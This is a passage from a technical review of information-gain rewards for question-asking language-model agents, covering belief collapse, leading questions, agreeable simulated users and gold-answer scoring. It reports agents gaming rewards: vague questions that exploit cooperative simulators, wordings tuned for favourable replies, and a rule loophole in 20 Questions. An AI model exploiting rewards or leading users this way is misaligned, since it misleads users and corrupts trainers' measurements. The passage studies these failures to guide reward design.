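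Jin and colleagues then added a small term to the objective to push entropy up or down. Pushing it down made the overconfidence worse, and pushing it up made it milder. The more entropy the model lost under a setting, the worse its calibration was. They call this a potential correlation, which is fair, but because they changed the pressure on entropy themselves, the evidence is somewhat stronger than if they had only observed the two changing together.

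The model could improve its answers without losing entropy. In another run, the researchers adjusted the entropy term during training to keep entropy near its original level. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept improving and ended higher than in the ordinary run, where entropy had collapsed early.

Zhao and colleagues, however, found that self-certainty separated right from wrong answers better after Intuitor training than after GRPO with an answer key, even though the model had become more confident overall. They used a different model and a different measure of confidence. Their test also checks only whether right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, so a model can pass it while being far too confident in everything. That may not matter for choosing the best of several answers, but a questioning agent has to decide whether it knows enough to stop asking, and that decision depends on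 the level of confidence as well as the ranking.

Rewarding correct answers therefore doesn't guarantee well-calibrated beliefs from which to compute an information-gain reward. If ordinary training already makes the policy overconfident, a reward based on the policy's own beliefs would be distorted from the start and would then favour attempts that increase the distortion. This is a prediction from the two sets of results, and none of these experiments tested it.

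### Agents that gather evidence

There is less evidence about agents that ask questions, and it is less direct. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* warns that rewards computed by the policy being trained carry a risk of collapse, but it bases the warning partly on research into other kinds of reward. Deng and colleagues plot the average information-gain reward during training, which can rise because the agent's questions are improving or because its confidence is growing too easily. Their higher success rate on service tasks is better evidence of useful learning, though it doesn't measure calibration either. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* reports that its agents learned to play 20 Questions and carried the skill over to new tasks. But its reward depends on the true target, so the result doesn't show what an entropy reward would do.

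Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, come closest to measuring belief collapse in agents that gather evidence. Their agents solve visual puzzles and don't question a user. In one task, an object is hidden under one of four cups, and the agent lifts cups one at a time until it is ready to answer. Before each action, it lists the answers it still considers possible. The simulator can compute exactly which answers remain possible, given the rules and everything the agent has seen, and compare the two lists.

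Suppose the agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding the object. A correct list names cups 2 and 4, and a list that names only cup 4 is overconfident. If the agent initially considered all four cups equally likely, a self-measured entropy reward would give 1 bit for the correct list and 2 bits for the overconfident one.

Sin and colleagues instead used a reward that compares the agent's action with what the evidence supports and doesn't depend on the agent's written list of possibilities. Training with this reward made agents much less likely to answer too early. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own list still named several possibilities, the untrained models answered 3% to 68% of the time, and the trained agents 0.1% to 2.2%. But over all turns the lists didn't become consistently more accurate, and when a trained agent listed a single possibility, it was often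 wrong. Some of those errors may come from misreading the pictures rather than from overconfidence.

The results show that an agent's actions can fail to match what it writes about its uncertainty. An untrained agent could write a good list of possibilities and then guess anyway. A reward for narrowing the list wouldn't fix that, and might teach the agent to cross out cup 2 before guessing cup 4.

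*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) describes another way poor beliefs can interfere with learning. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to gather information in two kinds of task, one of them medical, and rewarded only the outcome. The reward rose, but the agent became only slightly better at keeping track of what it had learned, and the information it gathered per turn levelled off or declined. Informative actions were much more strongly linked to reward when belief tracking was good than when the agent relied on its own tracking. If an agent doesn't use the answers it gets, a good question leads to little more reward than a bad one, so training does little to encourage good questions. A collapsed belief should cause the same problem, because an agent that is already 97% sure of A will make little use of the user's reply.

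## Leading and confirmatory questions, and the users who agree to them

An agent that wrongly favours one meaning can still recover by asking the user whether that meaning is right, as long as the user says no. If the user says yes too easily, the agent becomes even more confident in the wrong meaning, and a reward for reducing uncertainty reinforces this.

A confirmatory question is a yes-or-no question that checks the possibility the agent already favours. A leading question has wording that presupposes or suggests its answer. In the Sam example, "Is it the quarterly report?" is a plain yes-or-no question if the agent has no favourite. "Do you mean the quarterly report, to Lee?" is confirmatory if the agent favours A, but its wording is neutral. Changing it to "You mean the quarterly report, to Lee, right?" makes it leading as well. "What time should Lee get the quarterly report?" is leading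 without being a yes-or-no question. A user who replies "nine o'clock" leaves the agent's guesses about the report and the recipient uncorrected, though the agent asked about neither.

### What a truthful yes or no is worth

The mutual information between the meaning and the reply can also be written from the reply's side:

I(M;R) = H(R) − H(R|M)

Here H(R) is the entropy of the reply, and H(R|M) is how unpredictable the reply remains to someone who knows the meaning. A truthful user's yes or no depends only on the meaning, so H(R|M) is zero and the question is worth the entropy of its answer. If the chance of a yes is q, that entropy is

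h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

"Is it the quarterly report?" splits the four meanings evenly and gives 1 bit of information, compared with 0.81 bits for "Do you mean A?" An open question can give more because it has more possible answers, and "Which report, and which Sam?" gives the full 2 bits.

Checking one possibility at a time becomes less efficient as the list grows. With 16 equally likely meanings, four questions that each halve the list always find the right one, while asking about each meaning in turn takes 8.4 questions on average. But a confirmatory question can be the best yes-or-no question. When A has an 85% chance, as in the earlier example, "Do you mean A?" yields 0.61 bits of information on average, and "Is it the quarterly report?" yields only 0.47.

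People mostly agree with this way of valuing questions. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* had annotators choose between two questions from games of 20 Questions without seeing their scores. They chose the one with the higher expected gain in 76.5% of 200 pairs, and in 86.5% of the pairs where they felt confident. The models in those games narrowed the candidates quickly but had trouble separating the last few, partly because their later questions often had no clear yes-or-no answer for those candidates. Models that asked equally informative questions differed in how often they found the answer, because some made poor use of the replies.

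A question can be worth asking even when it brings little information. Suppose the agent correctly assigns a 97% probability that the user means report A, loses 100 points if it sends the wrong report, and loses 1 point if it interrupts the user. Asking "Do you mean A?" yields only 0.19 bits on average, much less than the 1 bit from asking which of two equally likely fonts to use. But it catches a mistake 3 times in 100, which avoids an average loss of up to 3 points. That is more than the 1 point lost by interrupting, so the agent should ask.

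An information reward can discourage such checks. Deng and colleagues reward a question when the exchange makes the user's true goal more probable. They compare two questions put to a customer in a simulated shop who wants to exchange a pair of sneakers and pay with a gift card. When the agent asked the customer to confirm the exchange, the customer said yes, and the question scored −0.05. Asking how the customer wished to pay scored 0.65, because the customer replied with the gift card's number. Deng and colleagues consider the confirmation question safe but useless.

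Yet in one reported failure, an agent upgraded an airline passenger's cabin without explicit consent. This broke the airline's policy, even though the cost turned out to fit the passenger's budget. Designers who want agents to confirm before acting have to reward confirmation separately.

### When the user says yes regardless

Now suppose the agent has 25% on each meaning and asks, "You mean A, right?" A user who means A always says yes. A user who means something else also says yes 80% of the time, perhaps because the wording makes yes the easy answer. The chance of a yes is

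0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85

and Bayes' rule gives

p(A|yes) = 0.25 / 0.85 ≈ 0.29

After a yes, the probability of A should be only 29%, and each other meaning should still have about 24%. The yes lowers the entropy by less than 0.01 bits. A no rules out A and lowers the entropy by 0.42 bits, but the user says no only 15% of the time. On average, the question lowers the entropy by about 0.07 bits.

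An agent that treats the yes as certainly true becomes 100% confident in A and records a gain of 2 bits. Its self-measured reward averages 1.76 bits over both answers, compared with 1 bit for asking which report the user means. If it then acts on its belief, it sends the right report to the right Sam 30% of the time after the leading question and 50% of the time after the useful one.

The gap between the information and the reward depends on how often the user gives a false yes, meaning a yes when the suggestion is wrong:

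| Chance of a false yes | What A deserves after a yes | Information (bits) | Recorded gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 77% | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| 80% | 29% | 0.07 | 1.76 |
| 100% | 25% | 0 | 2 |

When a user agrees more readily, a leading question reveals less but earns more reward, so training can favour whatever wording gets the most yeses. Suppose that in a GRPO group of four attempts, one asks the leading question and the user says yes, while the other three ask which report the user means. The leading question gets an advantage of +1.73 and the three useful questions get −0.58 each, so the update makes all three less likely.

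This arithmetic assumes that the agent takes the user's yes as true. An agent that used Bayes' rule to account for its users' habits would record 0.07 bits on average. The error comes from how the belief estimator, the model that computes the belief, interprets the reply. A separate estimator that took every yes as true would make the same error.

### Why people say yes

The 80% is a made-up figure, and survey researchers' estimates are much lower. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with an assertion regardless of its content. If that means a 10% chance of a false yes, "Do you mean A?" loses almost a third of its information. Survey guidelines advise against yes-or-no questions because of this bias.

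A question that presupposes something can do more than push a person towards answering yes. Loftus (1975) argued that questions asked soon after an event may distort a witness's memory of it. In one of the experiments, as Loftus later described it, people saw a sequence of events with no barn in it, then answered a question about how fast a white sports car was going when it passed the barn. Anyone who answers with a speed implicitly accepts that there was a barn.

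In an earlier experiment, described in Simply Psychology's *Loftus and Palmer (1974)*, 50 students who had watched a film of a car crash estimated how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, and another 50 estimated how fast they were going when they "smashed" each other. A week later, all of them answered a neutral yes-or-no question about whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but those who had heard "smashed" were more likely to say yes. So an agent that asks several questions in a row could get a false yes to a neutral question because of how it worded an earlier one.

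Chatbots can ask leading questions too. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), people watched a video of a robbery and then answered questions from a survey or a chatbot. One question mentioned the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. The chatbot, which could respond to what people said, amplified false memories.

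These results come from witnesses, who are in a different position from users giving instructions. Dodd, a psychologist who discussed Loftus's experiments, pointed out that the interesting case is a presupposition that might be true and that the listener can't check. Someone who wants the annual report sent to Ortiz can check a wrong guess at once. But a user planning a trip may have no settled view on the hotel, and an agent that asks "Which room do you want at the Grand?" may create the preference it then records. This can't happen in the same way in training, where the simulated user's intent is fixed in advance, so a leading question can only get the user to agree to something they don't want.

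### Testing the favourite guess

A leading question does the most damage when the agent asks about a favoured guess that is wrong. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted to language models a 1960 experiment by Wason on how people test their own guesses. Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and let them propose other triples to work it out. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who guesses "numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 or 1, 3, 5 is told that the triple fits, and so has no reason to drop the wrong guess. The six people who named the right rule on their first attempt had proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for those whose first answer was wrong.

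Klayman and Ha later used the name "positive test strategy" for the habit of trying cases that fit one's guess, and argued that it isn't necessarily a bias. It can show that a guess is wrong when the true rule is narrower than the guess. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the rule is "increasing even numbers", trying 1, 2, 3 gets the answer no. "Do you mean A?" is also a positive test, and it is safe with a truthful user, who says no if they mean anything else. An agreeable user says yes whether the guess is right or wrong, so the test fails as it did in Wason's task.

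Jhaveri and colleagues ran the task on eleven language models, with up to 45 tests per rule. Every model proposed more triples that fitted its guess than triples that contradicted it. The ratio of contradicting to fitting triples ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. The models found the rule in 6% to 73% of the games, and those that tried to contradict their guesses more often tended to find it more often. When the three Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, they found more rules, but their tests became more one-sided.

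Two instructions that psychologists had developed for people also helped the models. One was to make each new triple the opposite of the last in some respect. The other was to look for two rules at once, the hidden one and its complement. The instructions raised average success from 42% to 56% in the six models that reason before answering, but results for the other five were mixed. Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models to behave this way without the instruction, and the improvement carried over to another rule-finding task.

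The result applies only partly to agents that question users, because the feedback in these games was always truthful and the models weren't trained on information gain. It does suggest that a model already tends to check its best guess before such training starts, so a reward that is higher for a "yes" wouldn't have to create the habit.

### How agreeable are simulated users?

An agent learns to ask leading questions in training only if the simulated user answers yes when it shouldn't. The evidence on this is indirect and partly contradictory.

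Simulated users are easier for agents to work with than people are. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-Bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users, using the same agent throughout. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users gave more details at once and complained less. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and only 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages.

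The agent was less successful with four models trained to imitate people than with real customers, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models following instructions poorly rather than to realism. They tried once to make a simulator more realistic through its prompt. Some of its behaviours became closer to people's, but it became less realistic overall.

A cooperative user may still reject a wrong suggestion, however. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) provides more relevant evidence by comparing what people wrote next in real conversations with what a simulator wrote. It measures how much more the user pushes back when the assistant challenges their position than when it endorses it. The main GPT simulator changed its behaviour far less than real users did, and tended to repeat its request instead of objecting. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators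 behaved more like real users.

The main simulator's objections depended more on whether the assistant was judged to be wrong than on whether the assistant disagreed with the user. This may offer little protection against leading questions, because a model can detect a factual error using general knowledge but needs its instructions to determine that the user wants Ortiz and not Lee.

Language models also often fail to correct false presuppositions when they aren't playing a user. In *Cancer-Myth* (2025), patients' questions contained false assumptions about cancer, and no leading model of the time corrected more than 30% of them. GPT-4o corrected 5.8%. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) calls this failure accommodation, a linguistics term for listeners adjusting what they take to be true to fit what a speaker presupposes. One question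 presupposed an event the researchers had made up, in which a German politician held a language course at a rival party's conference. A Llama model answered that yes, the politician's own party had taken it badly.

Braun, on the other hand, found no general tendency to agree. Five models answered questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two options and then as yes-or-no questions. In English, the yes-or-no wording raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. Most of the models also answered "no" more often when "no" meant agreement, as in "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern. Braun concludes that these models are poor substitutes for human survey respondents.

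Suggestive wording still affected the answers in Braun's data. In English, all five models said yes more often to "Don't you agree that…" than to "Do you agree that…". The smallest Llama model's yeses rose from 2,279 to 2,532 out of 3,394. Braun warns that negative questions are ambiguous, so a yes doesn't always mean agreement. Even so, the result fits the worry about training better than the overall lean towards no would suggest. GRPO compares one wording with another, so an agent only needs a user whose answers shift with the wording, even if that user usually disagrees.

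### Simulated users that give too much away

A simulated user can spoil training by giving useful answers to vague questions, even if it never agrees to anything false. Deng and colleagues first trained their clarifying model with τ-Bench's standard simulated user, which is cooperative by design. The model soon settled on vague questions, such as whether the user had any more information to provide. The simulated user answered each one by revealing the next part of its hidden goal, so the questions earned high information-gain rewards. Vague questions failed in harder cases that needed precise ones, and they made conversations unnatural and repetitive. Deng and colleagues observed this in training but give no figures.

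This shortcut gives the agent real information, unlike belief collapse or a false yes. The reward correctly reflects that the agent knows more, but the question contributed little, since the simulated user would have given the same help after almost any question. Scoring against the true answer, as Deng and colleagues' reward did, doesn't prevent this.

Deng and colleagues changed the simulated user instead. Their Strict User Simulator, used only in training, reveals details of the task only when a question is specific and relevant. It answers a vague question with a reply such as "No, that's all" or a request to be more specific. If the agent writes a placeholder instead of a question, the simulator asks who the agent is talking to. For testing, they went back to the standard simulated user, so the agent's results don't depend on a strict one.

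CIGAsk, the method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, sets similar rules for its simulated user. It trains models to clarify questions about financial tables and other texts, with GPT-4o playing the user. GPT-4o is given the question the user meant, but is instructed that it doesn't know the answer and must never give figures from the data, since those would reveal the solution. It may supply only the one detail the agent asked for, in fewer than 20 words. If the agent asks "Which year?", GPT-4o gives only the year. If the agent asks for "more details", GPT-4o must ask which details.

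These rules remove the benefit of asking vague questions, but neither set specifies how the simulator should respond to a wrong suggestion. "You want it sent to Lee, right?" is specific and relevant, so it passes the tests that a vague question fails. A capable simulator whose instructions include the user's intent would probably answer "No, to Ortiz". If it doesn't, the agent can still use leading questions as a shortcut, even with a strict simulator.

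In *Aligning Medical Conversational AI through Online Reinforcement Learning with Information-Theoretic Rewards*, Verma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closer to a rule against false agreement. They train models to interview simulated patients. They give each patient a medical history and a list of absent symptoms, and instruct it to deny any symptom the history doesn't mention. The patient should therefore answer no to "You've had a fever, haven't you?" unless the history mentions a fever. The same idea could work for other agents if simulated users rejected every detail their instructions don't support, although real users often don't object to details they never thought about.

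Their reward has a different weakness, because it doesn't depend on the patient's reply. For each fact in the patient's history that hasn't come up yet, the method estimates the chance p that the question will bring it out. Most of the estimate comes from how closely the question's words match the fact, and the rest from another model's judgement of relevance. The question then earns 1 − h(p) bits for each fact. This is 0.71 bits at both the highest and lowest p the method allows, 0.95 and 0.05, and zero at 0.5. A question almost sure to miss a fact therefore earns as much as one almost sure to reveal it.

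Verma and colleagues add a separate score for the quality of the question, which may explain why training helped anyway. One model's score for the accuracy and completeness of the histories it wrote rose from 0.37 to 0.41 out of 1. The researchers don't report that any model exploited the formula.

### Questions that ask nothing

CIGAsk's designers describe two kinds of failed question. In self-completion, the model writes a question and then gives a plausible answer itself before the simulated user can reply. In declarative reformulation, it restates the user's request instead of asking anything. These were the most common failures. Failed questions became roughly twice as frequent when the designers removed a bonus that encourages the model to ask about ambiguous requests and discourages it from asking about clear ones.

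In the Sam example, self-completion would be "Which report do you mean? The quarterly one." A self-measured reward could give the model 1 bit for this, because its context now names a report, although the user never did. A restatement such as "So you want the report sent to Sam" is harmless, and the user's yes reveals nothing new. If the model adds a guess, as in "So you want the quarterly report sent to Sam", the restatement becomes a leading question.

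CIGAsk's information-gain reward is positive only if the user's reply makes the gold answer more likely, so neither failure should receive much of it. The bonus for asking about an ambiguous request doesn't depend on the reply, so in principle it could reward a failed question, but failures were more common without the bonus. They therefore look more like mistakes that training didn't remove than tricks that it taught. But they show that models ask such questions even without encouragement, so a badly designed reward could reinforce them.

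After training, CIGAsk's model also asked some confirmatory questions. When given trivia questions unlike its training data, it asked in one case whether the user meant the American gangster due for release from Alcatraz in November 1939. The paper counts this as a sensible clarification, and it may be one if the user is truthful. Another of the model's questions, "Which year are you asking about?", is safer because it gives the user no suggestion to agree with.

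### When the replies are wrong

CIGAsk's designers also tested how much depends on the simulated user. They replaced GPT-4o with two smaller models, gave each the same hidden intent, and kept the other settings the same. F1 measures how far the words of the final answer overlap with those of the gold answer:

| Simulated user | F1, all questions | F1 after asking | Ambiguous questions on which the agent asked |
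|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.783 | 0.752 | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.677 | 0.536 | 46% |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was almost as good as GPT-4o, but the agent asked about half as often with the 3-billion-parameter model and did much worse when it asked. In a manual check of eight ambiguous cases, the larger model's replies matched the hidden intent in all eight, while the smaller model's matched in only one. For example, when the agent asked which expense the user meant, the smaller model named research and development instead of selling and administrative costs.

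A good question that gets a wrong reply earns little or even loses points, so the agent has less reason to ask. If the small model also played the user in the test, some of the drop comes from misleading replies during the test rather than from worse training. The check covers only eight cases, and the paper's three printed examples are all open questions beginning with "which". In them, a simulated user fails to report its own intent. Such a user might also accept a wrong suggestion, but the paper didn't test that.

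### Has training produced leading questions?

None of these studies shows an agent learning to ask leading questions. Deng and colleagues found that training rewarded vague questions, which is the clearest observed case of an agent exploiting a simulated user to earn information gain.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) comes closest to showing an agent that learned to ask leading questions. It trained agents with the same simulated user at two temperatures, a setting that controls how much a language model's replies vary. With the nearly deterministic user, the agent's reward rose faster and ended higher, but its real performance on tasks deteriorated. With the more varied user, performance held up. *LOGIGEN* suggests that the agent had learned to phrase its queries so that the predictable user kept giving favourable replies. Leading questions would be one way to do this, but *LOGIGEN* bases its explanation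 on the gap between reward and performance rather than on an analysis of what the agent asked. Its remedy, the more varied user, makes it harder for the agent to find one wording that always works, but wouldn't help if the user agreed too readily in every style.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic study of how the choice of simulated user affects the assistant's ability to work with people. It notes that role-playing language models tend to be predictable and cooperative.

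The most useful missing measurement for leading questions is the false-yes rate, which is how often a simulated user accepts a suggestion that contradicts the intent given in its instructions. Measuring it would require no training. If the rate is close to zero and doesn't change with the wording, a leading question earns no more reward than a neutral one during training, and the problem would begin only when the agent talks to real people.

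## Rewards tied to the true answer

An entropy reward is as high for a false yes as for a true one. The most direct remedy is to use the gold answer and reward the agent for making that answer more probable, instead of for narrowing its belief. If m* is the meaning the user wants and b is the belief the agent reports, the reward for a turn is

log₂ b(m*) after − log₂ b(m*) before

Asking which report the user means still earns 1 bit, because a truthful reply doubles the probability of the right meaning, from 25% to 50%, whichever meaning is right.

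### Why an honest belief scores best

The agent doesn't know m*, so what matters is its average score over all the users who might have sent this request. Let p again be the correct belief given the evidence. The expected score for reporting b is

Σ p(m) log₂ b(m) = Σ p(m) log₂ p(m) − Σ p(m) log₂ [p(m) / b(m)] = −H(p) − D(p‖b)

The first term is minus the entropy of p, which doesn't depend on what the agent reports. The second, D(p‖b), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of b from p. It is zero when b equals p and positive otherwise, because ln x is never greater than x − 1. The expected score therefore peaks at b = p, which makes the logarithmic score a proper scoring rule. Subtracting the score from before the turn doesn't move the peak, because the earlier belief is already fixed.

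The agent that jumps from 25% on each meaning to 97% on A without any reply loses about 3.0 bits on average, whereas the entropy reward gave it 1.76. One time in four the user wants A, and the agent gains log₂(0.97/0.25), or 1.96 bits. Three times in four the probability of the right meaning falls from 25% to 1%, and the agent loses 4.64 bits. The agreeable user says yes to 80% of wrong suggestions, so by Bayes' rule a yes should raise the probability of A only to 29%. If the agent jumps to 97% after that yes, it loses about 2.7 bits on average. If it moves to 29%, it gains slightly more than zero. With such a user the agent does best by hardly changing its probabilities and asking something else.

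The gold-answer reward also corrects a fault of the entropy reward. Suppose 85% of users want A and the agent hears "no" to "Do you mean A?" Its entropy rises, so an entropy reward subtracts 0.74 bits. But the probability it gives to the meaning the user wants has risen from 5% to 33%, so the gold-answer reward gives 2.74 bits. A "yes" earns 0.23 bits. The average is 0.61 bits, which equals the mutual information, so when the agent's belief is correct, the two rewards agree on average and differ only on individual replies. *IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, describing its reward for search agents as a pointwise quantity rather than Shannon's information gain.

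### From pixels to search engines

The idea is older than language-model agents. In 2016, Bachman and colleagues built an image-viewing network and rewarded each look by how much it improved the log-likelihood of the true image. They also used the same score to train the network's predictions directly.

*Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization* (IGPO; Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to agents that query a search engine. After each search, IGPO inserts the gold answer into the transcript as if the agent had just written it, and averages the log-probabilities the current policy gives to the answer's tokens. The turn's reward is the change in this average since the previous turn, so it is negative if the average falls. As in Deng and colleagues' clarifying agent, but unlike in the 2016 network, the update doesn't differentiate the reward itself. The agent can therefore lose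 reward for a collapsed belief, but the reward never directly trains the belief towards the truth.

Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models with different combinations of rewards. The outcome reward is the word overlap (F1) between the agent's final answer and the gold one, and the figures are averages over seven question-answering benchmarks:

| Reward in training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
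| Outcome only | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

They conclude from the middle row that their reward "is not subject to reward hacking", because a badly designed reward would collapse without an outcome reward to stabilize it. This is good evidence that their reward avoids the runaway collapse that confidence rewards produced in mathematics. It is weaker evidence about calibration, which they didn't measure, and it has no bearing on leading questions, because a search engine has no tendency to agree with whoever is asking.

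In a second test, Wang and colleagues took questions that both the IGPO agent and the outcome-only agent had answered correctly, deleted the final answers, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro work out the answer from the reasoning alone. It succeeded on 94.6% of the smaller IGPO agent's traces and 91.2% of the outcome-only agent's. They take this as a sign that the IGPO agent's answers rest on better reasoning. That may be so, but a trace in which the agent states a lucky guess would also pass.

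Averaging over tokens gives short answers extra weight, so the expected score is highest when b is proportional to p divided by the answer's length. If two answers are equally likely but one has a single token and the other has four, the best belief puts 80% on the short answer and 20% on the long one. This follows from the arithmetic, and no one has reported it as a problem in training.

An agent can also raise the gold answer's probability and still answer wrongly. If that probability goes from 1% to 20% while a wrong answer sits at 60%, the agent earns 4.3 bits but gives the wrong answer. *CIGPO* sorted 3,972 runs of its document-reading agents by outcome. Correct runs had collected an average gain of 4.06, wrong ones 2.10, and badly formatted ones 2.97. The paper warns that some of the difference may come from easier questions. Wrong runs still collected about half as much gain as correct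 ones, which is a reason to keep the outcome reward.

### Twenty Questions

ΔBelief-RL, the method in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, is the nearest of these methods to an agent that questions a user. It trains a small Qwen3 model to play 20 Questions against a larger one, Qwen3-14B, which knows a secret English noun and answers yes or no. The questioner has 20 turns and no list of possible words. Its reward for turn t is

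outcome + λ max(log b_t − log b_{t−1}, 0) − penalties

Here b_t is the probability the policy gives to the secret word when the trainer prompts it with "Is the secret", and λ is the weight on the belief reward. Winning is worth 2 points. The penalties are 0.05 for each turn, 1 for a repeated question and 5 for an invalid one.

Before training, the researchers tested whether the signal could identify good questions. They had models propose eight questions per turn, simulated a reply to each, and kept the question whose reply most increased the probability of the secret word. Success rates rose for all three models. The method can't be used in actual play because it requires the secret word, but it is clean evidence that the signal picks out good questions, since no weights changed and the models couldn't have learned to distort the measurement.

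Training with the reward then gave these success rates on words the models hadn't seen:

| Questioner | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome only | Outcome and belief reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.0% | 16.5% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 24.4% | 33.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, with about 670 billion parameters, reached 14.4%. The trained 4B model did about as well when either of two much larger models played the answerer, so it hadn't just adapted to the model it trained with. The comparison with outcome-only training is slightly unfair because those agents got one score for a whole game, while the others got a score for each turn. The finer scoring may account for part of the gap.

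The belief reward helped only at small weights. A weight of 0.1 worked best, and training collapsed at weights of 0.5 or more. The paper attributes this to scale, since the outcome reward has a fixed range and changes in log-probability don't. The raw changes ran from about −22 to 24. At a weight of 0.5, a rise of 24 would earn 12 points, six times the reward for winning. The paper describes a collapse in training performance and doesn't state whether beliefs collapsed too.

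The agents did find one shortcut in the rules of the game. The answerer ended the game as soon as a question contained the secret word, even as an example, so the agents learned to ask about a category and list likely members in the same question, as in "a type of fruit, such as apple, banana, orange, or grape". In one printed game, the 4B agent won by naming three kinds of apple in a single question. The paper correctly calls this the optimal policy for that environment, though a person would find such questions odd. The shortcut doesn't explain all of the improvement. In a test where agents had to guess a city, automatic checks ruled out naming several candidates at once, and the 4B agent still beat its outcome-only counterpart by 12.6 percentage points.

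### Gains the user had no part in

In both IGPO and ΔBelief-RL, the gold answer sets the target for the agent's belief, but the current policy still supplies the probability of that answer. The score can therefore drift as the policy changes, which CIGAsk's frozen model is meant to prevent.

The agent's own words can also change the score. Suppose an earlier message makes it 97% likely that the user means A, but the agent's measured belief is still 25% on each of four meanings. The agent asks, "You mean the quarterly report, to Lee?" and the wording alone raises its belief in A to 97%. On average, this earns 1.76 bits before the user replies. The new belief is correct given the earlier message, so the score doesn't penalise the move. But the agent could have worked this out without asking, and the question earns a reward for information that the user didn't provide.

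An uninformed guess does worse. If the four meanings really are equally likely, an agent that names one and believes it loses about 3 bits on average, as before. A reward based on the gold answer therefore penalizes guesses that are wrong too often, but it can't distinguish a reply that informed the agent from a question that reminded the agent of something it already knew. To tell them apart, the trainer needs a second measurement with the reply masked.

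In IGPO, each rewarded turn includes the agent's reasoning as well as the search query and its results, so reasoning alone can raise the probability of the true answer. That may be harmless when the only aim is a right answer. In ΔBelief-RL, b_t is closer to the chance that the agent would name the secret word next than to a considered judgement that the word is correct, so mentioning apples probably raises b_t for every apple variety, whatever the answerer says. The ΔBelief-RL paper doesn't measure how much of each increase in b_t came before the answerer's reply.

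### Counting only the rises

Because ΔBelief-RL clips negative changes to zero, it can reward an agent more than once for the same increase in probability. If the agent's probability for the secret word goes from 10% to 40%, back to 10%, and up to 40% again, the agent receives a reward of 4 bits instead of 2.

The paper reports no such swings. In the 4B model's games, average belief in the secret word rose over many turns, but an average can hide swings in single games, and raw changes as low as −22 show that belief fell very sharply in some turns. A deliberate swing would also be hard to learn. ΔBelief-RL compares each turn with the same turn in other attempts and gives it no credit for later gains, so a turn that lowers belief gets no reward for making the next rise possible. IGPO does credit each turn with later gains, but it also counts the falls, so swings roughly cancel out. Combining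 clipping with credit for later gains would be riskier, but neither method does this.

Clipping has a more basic cost, which needs no swings at all. The logarithmic score deters overconfidence through its large losses, and clipping removes them. These are the average rewards in bits for the Sam request:

| What the agent does | Entropy reward | Gold-answer reward | Gold-answer reward, falls clipped |
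|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which report, gets a truthful reply | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jumps to 97% on A with no reply | 1.76 | −2.99 | 0.49 |
| Jumps to 97% on A after an agreeable yes | 1.76 | −2.70 | 0.58 |

The useful question still earns the most, so even the clipped version is better than an entropy reward. But the jump now earns more than a vague question that yields no information, and a policy that hasn't yet learned to ask good questions could drift towards making such jumps. This too is derived from the formula. The reward for winning discourages them, but nobody has tested which effect is stronger.

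In the paper's comparison, training went worse without clipping because large negative changes outweighed the reward for winning. A variant that measured change against a lagged copy of the policy had the same problem. Squashing the changes into a fixed range also did worse than clipping, because it shrank the differences between good questions and better ones.

Other methods keep the falls and still train well. Wang and colleagues rescale information gains and outcome rewards separately within each group so that neither outweighs the other. *TIPS*, another method for search agents, uses potential-based shaping to reward changes, including falls, in the likelihood a teacher model assigns to the correct answer. It reports better stability than its baselines and an F1 score 13.6% higher than PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method. Clipping therefore seems to be one way to fix a problem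 of scale, and probably not the best way to keep beliefs honest.

GRPO's rescaling can weaken the deterrent. Suppose the agent knows the user wants to send the quarterly report and correctly puts 60% on Lee as the recipient and 40% on Ortiz. In one of four attempts, it writes that the recipient is surely Lee, and its belief in Lee rises to 99%. Its belief doesn't change in the other three. The overconfident attempt gains 0.72 bits if the recipient is Lee and loses 5.32 if it is Ortiz, for an average loss of 1.7 bits. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so this attempt scores +1.73 when it is right and −1.73 when it is wrong, however large the loss was. Since it is right 60% of the time, its average score is +0.35 and training reinforces it.

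The effect shrinks when the other attempts vary more, and in the example with four equally likely meanings, the jump still scores badly because it is usually wrong. The danger is greatest when the agent favours an answer that is more likely than not to be right, which is common when it is deciding whether to ask one more question.

### Being wrong on purpose

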